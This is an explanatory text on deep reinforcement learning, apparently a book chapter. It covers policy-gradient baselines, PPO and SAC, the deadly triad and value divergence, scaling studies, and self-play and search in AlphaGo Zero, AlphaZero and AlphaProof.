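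The agent plays an episode and then makes each action it took more likely in proportion to the return. The resulting gradient estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals the true gradient on average, but it is very noisy. If an agent plays 50 good moves and one blunder and loses the game, all 51 moves get the same blame. It becomes clear which move was at fault only over many games. An easy improvement is to credit each action only with the rewards that came after it, since an action cannot affect earlier rewards.

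### Why subtract a baseline?

A much larger improvement comes from subtracting a baseline b from the return, so that the agent reinforces actions that did better than b and discourages those that did worse. This seems as if it should change the direction of learning, but on average it changes nothing. The contribution of the baseline in a given state is

Σ π(a | s) b ∇ln π(a | s) = b Σ ∇π(a | s) = b∇1 = 0

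because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1. Williams proved that the estimate stays unbiased for any baseline that does not depend on the action chosen. The analysis offered no basis for picking the best one, though researchers already believed that comparing rewards with a running average worked better than using no baseline.

In an example policy update, an agent has two actions with logits of 0, so each has a probability of 0.5. It samples the first action and receives a reward of 1. The baseline is 0.5 and the step size is 1. For softmax, the gradient of ln π(a) is 1 − π(a) for the chosen action's logit and minus the other action's probability for the other logit, here +0.5 and −0.5. The first logit therefore rises by 1 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.25 and the second falls by 0.25. The first action's probability rises to e^0.25/(e^0.25 + e^−0.25), or about 0.62.

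If the second action always earns 0, sampling it would have changed its logit by (0 − 0.5) × 0.5 = −0.25 and the first action's logit by +0.25, the same update as sampling the first action. Without a baseline, the first logit would have increased by 0.5 after sampling the first action and stayed the same after sampling the second. The first logit's average change is 0.25 in both cases, but with the baseline it changes by 0.25 whichever action is sampled.

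A baseline helps more when rewards are large. If both rewards were 100 higher, an agent without a baseline would change the first logit by +50.5 or −50, depending on which action it sampled. The average change would still be 0.25, but the agent would need about 40,000 samples to reduce the typical error in its estimate to 0.25. With a baseline of 100.5, the change is again 0.25 every time. Real environments have other sources of chance, so a baseline never removes all the noise.

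### Actor-critic methods

A good baseline should depend on the state. A return of 10 is disappointing in a winning position and excellent in a losing one, so the natural choice is the value function V(s). An actor-critic method trains a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic). The update then multiplies ∇ln π by an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better the action was than the agent could expect in that state.

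The simplest estimate is the temporal-difference error, which is available after one step. It is much less noisy than a full return because it replaces everything that happens later with the critic's prediction, but if that prediction is wrong, the estimate is wrong too. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, actor-critic methods use bootstrapping to reduce variance and speed up learning, but this also introduces bias.

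Many methods let the designer choose a compromise. Generalised advantage estimation adds up the errors δ of successive steps, with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ each time:

A = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, only the first error counts. If λ = 1 and the agent plays the episode to the end, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave the observed return minus V(s), so the agent uses the critic only as a baseline.

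Because the policy gradient is an average over the current policy's behaviour, a basic actor-critic method cannot use DQN's replay memory. In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) instead ran several copies of the agent in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. The agents are in different situations at any moment, so their combined data are less repetitive than successive frames of one game. The actor-critic version surpassed the previous best Atari results in half the training time, on one multi-core processor instead of a graphics card.

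### Proximal policy optimisation

Basic policy-gradient methods use each batch of experience for one update and then discard it. After that update, the data no longer come from the current policy, and Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) report in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that taking more gradient steps on the same batch often leads to "destructively large policy updates". A bad policy then collects bad data, which makes recovery harder. An earlier method, trust region policy optimisation, explicitly limited how far each update could change the policy on average, but it was complicated to implement.

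Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), developed at OpenAI, gets a similar effect with a simple change to the objective. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. It starts at 1. PPO maximises

E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A ) ]

where A is the estimated advantage and the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The usual ε is about 0.2.

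Suppose an action had a probability of 0.5 and turned out better than expected. Raising its probability increases the objective until the probability reaches 0.6, where ρ is 1.2. Above that, the objective is flat, so this sample no longer changes the policy. For an action that turned out worse than expected, the objective becomes flat once the probability falls to 0.4. The minimum matters when updates from other samples have moved the policy the wrong way, for example by making a bad action more likely. The clip does not apply in that case, so the gradient still lowers the action's probability.

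Clipping removes the incentive to change the policy too far, but it doesn't strictly limit the change. At ρ = 1, PPO's gradient is the same as an ordinary actor-critic method's, so the single large step in the two-action example would still have taken the probability to 0.62. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns against treating clipping as a safety guarantee.

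In each round of PPO, several copies of the agent each play a fixed number of steps. The program uses the critic to estimate the advantages, updates the policy by making several passes over the data in small batches, and then discards the data and starts again with the updated policy. Designers often add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is, so that the agent does not stop exploring too early.

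To test whether clipping mattered, Schulman and colleagues trained agents on seven simulated robotics tasks for a million steps each, with three runs per task. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Agents trained with clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Those trained with the main alternative, a penalty for changing the policy, averaged between 0.62 and 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, worse than random, mainly because of a very low score on one task.

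The Atari results were more mixed. PPO learned faster, with the highest average score over the whole of training in 30 of 49 games. But ACER, a more complicated actor-critic method that reuses old data from a replay memory, scored highest over the last 100 episodes in 28 games, compared with 19 for PPO.

### Replay for continuous actions

Other methods keep DQN's replay memory and add an actor to handle continuous actions. The critic learns Q(s, a) from stored steps. The actor learns to output actions that have high Q-values by the critic's estimate, which avoids a search over every possible action for the maximum. The best-known examples are TD3, whose actor outputs a single action with random noise added afterward, and soft actor-critic (SAC), whose actor outputs a probability distribution over actions.

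Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSAC*, give SAC's target as

y = r + γ[ min Q(s′, a′) − α ln π(a′ | s′) ]

The last term rewards the policy for staying random, and α sets the size of that reward. The minimum is over two separately trained critics. An actor trained to maximize a critic's estimate tends to choose actions whose value the critic has overestimated, and taking the lower of two estimates reduces this bias. SAC also has target networks, but instead of copying the current weights into them at intervals, it moves their weights slightly towards the current ones at every update.

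### Which methods people use in 2026

PPO's main weakness is that it discards its data, which matters little when new data are quick to generate. A modern simulator can run thousands of copies of a robot at once on a graphics card. PPO works well in that setting, is fairly easy to tune, and handles both discrete and continuous actions. Parr called it the most popular method as of autumn 2025, and *QTOP* (2026) still describes it as the most common choice for training across many parallel simulations.

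PPO is also a standard starting point for training language models from reward, where each action is the choice of the next piece of text. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, proposes a replacement for PPO's clip. A popular variant of PPO, group-relative policy optimisation, drops the critic and uses the average reward of several answers to the same question as the baseline.

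Off-policy methods such as SAC and TD3 are more attractive when steps are hard to collect, as on a physical robot, because they can learn from the same step many times. However, they are less stable. Their critics learn from targets that depend on their own predictions, so errors can build up over many updates, especially for actions that are rare in the replay memory. Both methods use the replay memory and target network from DQN, which cannot handle continuous actions.

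Direct comparisons give conflicting results on which approach is better. *PPO vs. SAC* (2026) trained a simulated space robot to reach targets with two arms without letting them collide. With 4 million steps and five runs each, SAC had a mean success rate of 78.6% and PPO 7.4%. PPO tended to collect intermediate rewards without finishing the task. The paper attributes this to PPO's failure to reuse data, but that is probably only part of the explanation, because PPO still behaved this way with 12.5 times as much training.

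*LocoMuJoCo* (2026) found the opposite on a simulated humanoid that had to imitate 13 recorded movements. PPO reached an average return of about 1,530, SAC 1,260 and TD3 1,080, across 65 runs each. However, all three methods used the same settings, which may have suited PPO better than the others.

There is growing evidence that PPO's lead in parallel simulation owes a lot to such details. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) traces SAC's poor results there to several fixable problems. One is incorrect handling of episodes that the simulator cuts off at a time limit, which gives the critic biased targets to learn from. Another is a mismatch between the range of actions the policy explores at first and the range the robot needs.

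With such problems fixed, off-policy methods can be faster than PPO even when data are easy to generate. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues at Amazon used tuned versions of SAC and TD3 to train humanoid robots to walk over rough ground while being pushed (*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, 2025). Training took 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and PPO was much slower under the same conditions. Kim and colleagues compared their version of SAC with PPO and other methods on more than 60 tasks in 10 simulators. Their version roughly matched PPO on simpler robots, such as four-legged walkers, and did much better on humanoids and dexterous hands.

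The two teams reached these results with nearly opposite methods. Seo and colleagues found that more updates per simulation step usually made training faster. Kim and colleagues made only two updates for every 1,024 new steps, and used a network of 2.5 million weights, at least five times the usual size. A network that large would normally make the critic less stable, so they also strictly limited the size of its weights and internal signals.

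## Why is deep reinforcement learning unstable, and does it scale?

Temporal-difference learning provably converges to the correct values when it stores them in a table. When a neural network replaces the table, the estimates can grow without limit, even in a problem with no rewards. If training breaks down in this way, a larger network or more computation cannot improve the agent's behaviour.

### The deadly triad

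Sutton and Barto's textbook gives the name "deadly triad" to the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data. DQN uses all three.

Their two-state example has a single weight, w. The estimated value of the first state is w and that of the second is 2w. The first state always leads to the second and every reward is 0, so both true values are 0, and w = 0 would be exactly right. Suppose the agent updates only the first state. The temporal-difference error is γ(2w) − w, which gives

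w ← w + α(2γ − 1)w = [1 + α(2γ − 1)]w

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, each update multiplies w by 1.098. If w starts at 1, it reaches about 11,500 after 100 updates and keeps growing. The first estimate never reaches its target, because raising the estimate by 1 raises the target by 1.98.

Removing any one of the three ingredients stops the growth. With a separate table entry for each state, updating the first state would not change the second state's value, so the target would stay fixed. Without bootstrapping, the agent would use the actual return, which is 0, and each update would multiply w by 0.9.

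On-policy data also solve the problem. In the version in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the second state leads back to itself, so an agent that follows its own policy spends nearly all its time there. Each update of the second state multiplies w by 0.996. It takes 24 of these updates to undo one update of the first state, so updating the two states equally often is not enough.

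*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the triad to explain why TD-Gammon worked. TD-Gammon bootstrapped and used a neural network, but it learned from its own current play, so it avoided the third ingredient, off-policy data. In 1995 Leemon Baird built a six-state problem with all three ingredients, in which the weights grow without bound. The survey also says that any two ingredients are safe together, which is too strong for neural networks, because the convergence guarantee that *Reinforcement Learning* cites for on-policy data covers only weighted sums of fixed features.

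*Reinforcement Learning* attributes the instability to the fact that bootstrapping methods usually do not minimise a fixed objective, because each update also moves the target. In the two-state example, freezing the target for a while, as DQN does, only slows the growth of w, because w moves towards 1.98 times its frozen copy and each refresh nearly doubles the target again.

### How often do deep agents diverge?

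DQN learned to play Atari games anyway. To find out why, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues trained variants of it on 57 games, with 336 combinations of settings and three runs of each (*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, 2018). They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and used a discount factor of 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. They called any estimate beyond that "soft divergence".

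No run diverged without bound, but soft divergence occurred in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning. Estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100. The two-state example behaves the same way with a second learnable weight, so a network's extra flexibility may explain why its estimates recover.

The rate of soft divergence changed as the theory predicts, except in response to network size. Plain Q-learning showed soft divergence in 94% of runs when it bootstrapped after one step, but in only 21% when it added up ten real rewards first. Replaying surprising steps more often, which takes the data further from the agent's own behaviour, raised the rate from 52% to 77%. Van Hasselt and colleagues expected larger networks to be more stable because they can keep states apart, but the rate for plain Q-learning rose from 53% with small networks to 67% with larger ones, though the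 larger networks still played better.

Agents with unrealistic value estimates usually scored poorly, so soft divergence does matter. The study shows that the triad is less harmful in practice than in the textbook, at least for agents like DQN, but its runs lasted only 20 million frames and its networks were small even for 2018.

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, looked for conditions that make a small update safe by ensuring it is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the largest error across all states and actions. An algorithm they designed around these conditions learned simulated robotics tasks stably without a target network.

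### Overestimation

Another problem with Q-learning is that it takes the highest of several noisy estimates, which is usually too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is +1 in three cases out of four, so its average is 0.5. With ten such actions, the average is 0.998.

Bootstrapping passes this error back from state to state. If the maximum is 0.5 too high in every state and γ is 0.99, the estimates end up too high by b, where b = 0.99(b + 0.5), so b = 49.5. An equal error everywhere would do little harm, because it would not change the ranking of actions. In practice, the estimates are noisiest for actions the agent has rarely tried, so the highest estimate tends to belong to one of those.

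Double Q-learning uses one network to pick the best action and another to value it, so if the first network overrates an action by chance, that error does not carry into the learning target. In DQN, the current network can pick the action and the target network can value it. Van Hasselt and colleagues also tested the reverse arrangement, which corrects for overestimation but loses the benefit of a frozen target. It reduced soft divergence from 61% of runs to 33%. With both the correction and the frozen target, the rate was about 10%.

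### Data that change with the policy

An agent can also stall without any bootstrapping, because its policy determines what data it gets. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this with a tiny problem that has two situations and two actions. The agent learns by policy gradient and earns 1 for choosing the action that matches the situation. One of its weights favours the same action in both situations, so learning about one situation partly undoes learning about the other.

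Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of acting correctly in the two situations. With very small steps, p₁ changes at the rate

2p₁²(1 − p₁)² − p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)

The subtracted term is the interference. If p₁ is 0.1 and p₂ is 0.5, p₁ changes at a rate of about −0.006 and p₂ at about +0.10, so the agent gets worse in the situation it already handled badly. The interference disappears once p₂ is close to 1, but by then the agent rarely acts correctly in the first situation and has few rewards to learn from. At p₁ = 0.01, it learns more than 600 times more slowly than at 0.5, so its total score stays on a long plateau.

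Schaul and colleagues call this ray interference because a plot of the learning paths looks a bit like a ray fish. With eight situations, the agent tends to learn the last ones one at a time, and each plateau is exponentially longer than the one before. Supervised learning on the same problem has no plateaus, because the learner receives the right answer whatever it would have done. Training on off-policy data from random actions also removes the plateaus, even though off-policy data makes value estimates less stable.

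The paper suggests that ray interference may explain plateaus in Atari games such as Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent must both eat ghosts and avoid them, but it notes that many complex tasks show no plateaus.

### Do bigger networks help?

For years, value-based agents mostly did not improve as their networks grew, although they should if the Bitter Lesson holds for reinforcement learning. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that simply widening or deepening a value network often makes it worse, and attributes this to overfitting, unstable optimisation and plasticity loss (a declining ability to learn new things).

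Part of the explanation is the same as in the w and 2w example. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) found that training a small critic on larger batches made it fit its targets better on the training data but worse on held-out steps. They then trained a second critic to fit the main critic's targets without influencing them. When the main critic was small, even a much larger second critic did badly on the held-out steps. The targets themselves were poor, probably because a small network cannot correct one estimate without disturbing others.

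This seems to contradict the 2018 finding that larger networks diverge more, probably because Fu and colleagues used networks with built-in normalisation, which keeps internal signals at a steady scale, while the 2018 networks had none. Several recent results suggest that normalisation matters more than size. In *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a critic without normalisation almost entirely failed to learn to insert a peg, and adding either of two quite different kinds of normalisation fixed the problem. *Momba* (2026), which trains agents with several objectives, found that a plain two-layer critic with a squared-error loss performed poorly at every size tested.

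Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) take normalisation furthest in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*. As weights grow during training, a gradient step of the same size changes them by a smaller proportion, so some layers nearly stop learning while others change too fast. Their network, SimbaV2, rescales its main weights to a fixed length after every update. It also rescales its internal signals to a fixed length.

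SimbaV2 also replaces the critic's squared error with a classification loss. The critic assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of possible returns, and the probability-weighted average is the Q-value. A single wildly wrong target produces a huge gradient under squared error, but under the classification loss the gradient on each logit is the difference between two probabilities, so its size can't exceed 1.

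On 57 simulated control tasks, with a million steps each, SimbaV2 averaged 0.892 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.780 for its predecessor Simba and 0.554 for ordinary SAC. Using the squared error instead lowered SimbaV2's score to 0.846. On five hard humanoid tasks, Simba stopped improving as its critic grew, while SimbaV2 kept improving up to the largest size tested, 17.8 million weights. Making four times as many updates per step raised SimbaV2's overall average only to 0.911, an increase within the margin of error.

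Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, combined the same two remedies in critics of up to a billion weights. An agent that learned one task stopped benefiting from more weights at about 64 million, but one that learned many tasks together was still improving beyond 250 million. So a large network may need varied experience to benefit from its size. Plain networks got worse as they grew, even with varied experience.

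### A thousand layers

All of these critics bootstrap, and they benefit mainly from width. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, got large gains from depth using contrastive reinforcement learning, which does not bootstrap. The agent practises reaching goals, and its critic learns to tell which future states come from the same recorded attempt as the current state and action and which come from other attempts. The right answers come from the recording, so the critic does not depend on its own estimates.

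The scores below are the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near its goal:

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm Push Easy | 308 | 762 |
| Ant Big Maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid Big Maze | 0.06 | 59 |

Performance often improved in jumps as networks got deeper. With 4 layers, the humanoid threw itself towards the goal; with 16 it walked, and with 256 it learned to vault over a wall in a maze. The largest networks had 1,024 layers in the critic and 512 in the actor. SAC and TD3 gained nothing from more than four layers on the same tasks, which suggests that depth is hard to use more because of bootstrapping than because of reward or trial and error in general.

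To separate the effect of learning from that of exploration, Wang and colleagues had one network collect data while a deep and a shallow network both learned from it. The deep learner did much better when the data came from a deep network, but both learners did badly when it came from a shallow one. A larger network therefore helps partly because it finds better data to learn from, which is the feedback loop that advocates of self-improvement hope for.

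However, with a fixed dataset, going from 4 to 64 layers sharply reduced performance in two of three environments. Training on one maze took about 3 hours with 4 layers and 134 hours with 1,024. The method also covers only tasks that a designer can define as reaching a goal.

### Can anyone predict what more computation will buy?

Developers of language models use scaling laws, formulas fitted to small training runs, to predict how well a much larger run will perform. Such laws would be useful for agents too, but an agent's data change as it learns, and its score may jump or stall.

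Fu and colleagues fitted a law that predicts how much data a value-based agent needs to reach a given score, based on the size of its network and the number of updates per step. Its predictions were off by 18% on average for combinations outside the fitted range. Compared with the best split of extra computation between the two, putting it all into more updates required 26% more data, and putting it all into a larger network required 11% more.

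The most complete study so far is *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), by Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They wanted to predict the best settings and network size, and the resulting performance. They used A2C, a simple actor-critic method, to train agents from scratch in two games that generate new levels automatically: Starpilot, a space shooter, and Craftax, in which the agent gathers resources, fights and explores dungeons.

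Average return was a poor measure because designers choose reward sizes by hand, and equal gains in reward need not mean equal progress. The team instead used Elo, the chess rating system. They ran every agent on the same 1,024 reserved levels and treated each level as a match between each pair of agents. The agent with the higher return won. They then computed ratings from the win rates and set the random policy at zero.

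In the first stage, they tried 49 combinations of batch size and learning rate on four network sizes at each of several budgets. Laws fitted up to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations gave nearly the best settings at 10¹⁷. In Craftax, the predicted settings earned an average return of 63.5, and the best ones 64.8. In the second stage, they varied the network size at each budget and fitted a curve to find the best one. The table gives the results, where C is the total number of operations:

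| | Starpilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Best batch size grows as | C^0.39 | C^0.26 |
| Best learning rate changes as | C^−0.02 | C^−0.08 |
| Best network size grows as | C^0.44 | C^0.43 |
| Elo gained per tenfold increase in C | 241 | 224 |
| Elo predicted at 10¹⁹ | 1,393 | 2,267 |
| Elo achieved at 10¹⁹ | 1,312 | 2,186 |

Network size here means operations per frame, so with a fixed computation budget, a smaller network trains on more frames. With ten times the budget, the best network is about 2.7 times as large and trains on about 3.7 times as many frames. A gain of 241 Elo means the new agent beats the old one on about 80% of levels.

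At 10¹⁸ operations, ten times beyond the data used for fitting, the predicted Elo was 41 points too high in Starpilot and 45 too low in Craftax. The predicted best network size was off by 31% in Starpilot and 3% in Craftax. Predictions from scaling laws fitted to average return were much less accurate.

After working out how to allocate computation, the team made one large run per game at 10¹⁹ operations, with ten random seeds each. In Craftax, the agent scored 54.0% using a simple method from 2016, more than double the previous published best of 20.6%. It trained on 135 billion frames, about 34 times as many as the earlier agent, because the team aimed to make the best use of computation, not data.

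Both large runs fell about 80 Elo short of the prediction. In Craftax, the agents with the predicted network size gained only about 123 Elo between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ operations, little more than half the gain the law predicts. One run per game is too few to tell whether the curve is starting to flatten, but the shortfalls are a reason not to extrapolate much further.

### Why Zheng and colleagues doubt a universal law

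At small compute budgets, Craftax was an exception to the pattern that the best network size always grows with the budget. The larger of two networks performed better at 10¹⁴ operations, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴, and better again at 10¹⁵.

Zheng and colleagues suspect ray interference. On most levels of Craftax, the agent must defeat at least eight enemies to open the way to the next level. On the first level the way is already open, but it lies inside a mountain and is hard to reach. Agents first learned to fight. At around 3 × 10¹⁴ operations, they learned to reach the dungeon, which earns more reward, and stopped fighting. Because they were replacing one skill with another, they did not need a larger network, and the smaller one could train on more frames with the same amount of computation.

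The agents' records of enemies defeated and dungeons entered fit this explanation, but the team presents it as a conjecture and did not test it by changing the game's rules. They conclude that scaling depends on how rewards are arranged in an environment, and they argue against expecting a scaling law for every environment. Their evidence is one reversal in one game, and the overall trend continued despite it. But Craftax gives rewards fairly steadily. In an environment where one skill blocks another for longer, small runs could all level off at the same point and wouldn't show what a larger run would do.

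## How did self-play and search take agents past human level?

Board games are the clearest case so far of programs improving themselves beyond the level of the best human players. These programs learned by self-play. In Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), DeepMind combined self-play with search, in which the program examines possible continuations before choosing a move.

### TD-Gammon

TD-Gammon, the backgammon program from 1992, already trained by self-play. Its network started with random weights and chose the moves for both sides. Tesauro (1995) recalls in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that its games at first often lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play. Within a few thousand games, the network learned to hit the opponent's pieces and protect its own.

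The first version of TD-Gammon lost 13 points over 51 games against top players. A later one lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. Experts also learned from the program. For 30 years, they had played the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 by putting a piece where the opponent could easily hit it. TD-Gammon rated a different move higher, and by 1995 nearly every expert had switched to it.

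Tesauro thought the dice had helped, because they push the program into varied positions and ensure that games end. In a game without chance, a program that trains against itself might see only a narrow range of positions and develop a "horrible strategy" that still works in self-play. Researchers had already run into this problem in checkers and Go. Tesauro expected such games to need another source of noise.

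### How AlphaGo Zero learns

The first versions of AlphaGo learned from human expert moves before playing against themselves. One of them beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues then trained AlphaGo Zero from random weights, with no human games (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*).

AlphaGo Zero's network takes a board position and outputs p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate of the game's result from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

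Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which build up a tree of possible continuations. For every move in the tree it stores the network's probability P, the number n of simulations that have tried the move, and the average value Q of the positions they reached. At each position, a simulation follows the move with the highest

Q + cP√N/(1 + n)

where N is the number of visits to all the moves from that position and c sets how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the network considers likely and that few simulations have tried. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program updates Q for every move on the way there.

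Suppose c is 1.5 and a position has two possible moves, with 40 visits between them. The network prefers move A (P = 0.7), which 30 simulations have tried, with an average value of 0.1. Move B (P = 0.3) has had 10 simulations and averages 0.3. The scores are

A: 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.7 × √40/31 ≈ 0.31

B: 0.3 + 1.5 × 0.3 × √40/11 ≈ 0.56

so the next simulation tries B. If the averages stayed the same, the search would try B 33 times in a row before going back to A, and B would then have 43 of the 73 visits.

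At the end of the search, the program turns the visit counts into probabilities π. In the example, π is 59% for B and 41% for A, although the network had given A 70%. The search has improved on the network's policy by looking ahead. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, and after that it plays the most visited move. It also adds the outside noise that Tesauro had called for to the network's probabilities for the current position, so the search sometimes tries moves to which the network gives a low probability.

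When the game is over, the rules give a result z for each position, +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the weights θ to minimise

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. The third, scaled by a small constant k, keeps the weights from growing too large. In the example, if v was 0.2 and the player won, the first term is 0.64. The second term pushes the network's probability for B up from 0.3 towards 0.59.

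The updated network then guides the next round of searches. Because its first guesses are better, the same 1,600 simulations find better moves, which become the new training targets. Like most reinforcement learning, this process alternates between estimating values and improving the policy, and here it uses search to improve the policy.

The loop also avoids two difficulties of learning from reward. A reward scores only the action the agent took, whereas the search gives the network a target for every possible move. The network also learns its value estimate from the actual results of games, which removes bootstrapping, one of the three elements of the deadly triad. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly throughout training.

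The finished program still depended heavily on search. Its Elo rating was 5,185, but its network alone, playing the move with the highest probability, reached only 3,055. This rating is slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015.

### Results in Go, chess and shogi

AlphaGo Zero's first run took three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and at the end of the run it beat that version 100–0. A second run, with a larger network, took 40 days and 29 million games and produced a program that beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and hand-designed features, and it had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

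The team also compared self-play with imitation by training a network of the same design on expert games. That network predicted human professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, and at first it was also the stronger player, but AlphaGo Zero surpassed its playing strength within a day. This is good evidence that, for Go at least, imitation limits playing strength in a way that self-play does not. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered many standard human sequences and came to play some new ones more often. But it learned to handle ladders, chases across the board that human beginners learn early, only late in training.

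AlphaGo Zero still made use of a few facts about Go, such as that rotating the board changes nothing. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, dropped these and applied one algorithm, AlphaZero, to three games with almost the same settings. They trained a separate network for each game and then played 100-game matches against leading programs:

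| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Games of self-play | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) |
| Wins | 28 | 90 | 60 |
| Draws | 72 | 2 | 0 |
| Losses | 0 | 8 | 40 |

The champion chess and shogi programs Stockfish and Elmo relied on fast search and extensive human knowledge of the games. Stockfish examined 70 million positions per second, while AlphaZero examined only 80,000 because its network directed the search towards promising moves.

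The training times are short only because Silver and colleagues used 5,000 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network. On a single chip, generating the chess games alone would have taken about five years.

### What games have and most tasks lack

AlphaZero's loop of self-play and search needed the exact rules of the game, because looking 20 moves ahead is useful only if the program can compute the position each move leads to. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned to predict what it needed for planning instead. The loop also needs games that can be played quickly. A person would need about 5,000 years to play 44 million one-hour chess games without a break.

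A game also has an unambiguous outcome, so nobody has to judge how well the program did. In self-play, the opponent always matches the learner's skill. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game and can't tell from the results which moves were better than others. A program that plays a copy of itself wins about as often as it loses, at any level.

Medicine has almost none of the advantages that games offer. A doctor cannot simulate a patient exactly or try a treatment a million times, and has to weigh a longer life against side effects. Tesauro pointed out in 1995 that researchers who moved from games to robotics or financial trading might be unable to simulate the whole environment. A trading program, for example, might have only a fixed amount of market history to learn from.

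### The same loop in mathematics

Mathematics written in a formal language has exact rules and a clear outcome, but it has no opponent. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains how DeepMind dealt with the lack of an opponent in AlphaProof.

AlphaProof works in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The state is what remains to be proved and what AlphaProof may assume. An action is a "tactic", a short command that might simplify an expression or split a goal into parts. Every tactic earns a reward of −1, so shorter proofs have a higher return. If a tactic splits a goal, AlphaProof has to prove every part, and the return is that of the part with the longest proof.

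The search chooses tactics with almost the same formula as AlphaGo Zero. When a goal splits into parts, it favours the part that looks hardest, because the whole proof fails if that part fails.

Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof started from human data. Its network of 3 billion weights first learned to predict text by training on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematics. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs people had written in Lean. Reinforcement learning began only once the network could already produce valid steps.

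AlphaProof needed far more practice problems than people had written in Lean. The team therefore trained a language model to translate about a million maths problems from ordinary language into Lean. It produced many versions of each, for a total of about 80 million formal problems. Many of the translations were wrong. On 50 representative Olympiad problems, the model's first attempt was right 60% of the time. But a wrong translation is still a precise statement, so AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove it and learn from the result.

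A scheduling program, the "matchmaker", mostly assigned new problems and problems that AlphaProof had solved in some recent attempts but not in others. It gave low priority to problems that AlphaProof always or never solved. This selection served the same purpose as an evenly matched opponent in self-play. But translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than the 80,000 that the main training took.

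AlphaProof trained only on attempts that ended in a proof or disproof, and Lean checked all of these.

For a hard problem, AlphaProof can also run the whole loop again on that problem alone. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, including simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof practises on these and keeps returning to the original. Hubert and colleagues measured what this adds on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (without geometry) and from the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates:

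| Method | Computation per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Practice on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Practice on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The practice runs used at least 100 times as much computation as the longer search, so the table does not show that practice is better than a search using the same amount of computation. With practice on variants, AlphaProof solved 76% of the Olympiad number theory problems but only 20% of the combinatorics problems.

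At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. It practiced on variants of each problem for two to three days before finding a proof. AlphaGeometry 2, another DeepMind system, solved the geometry problem, but neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, a language model suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones.

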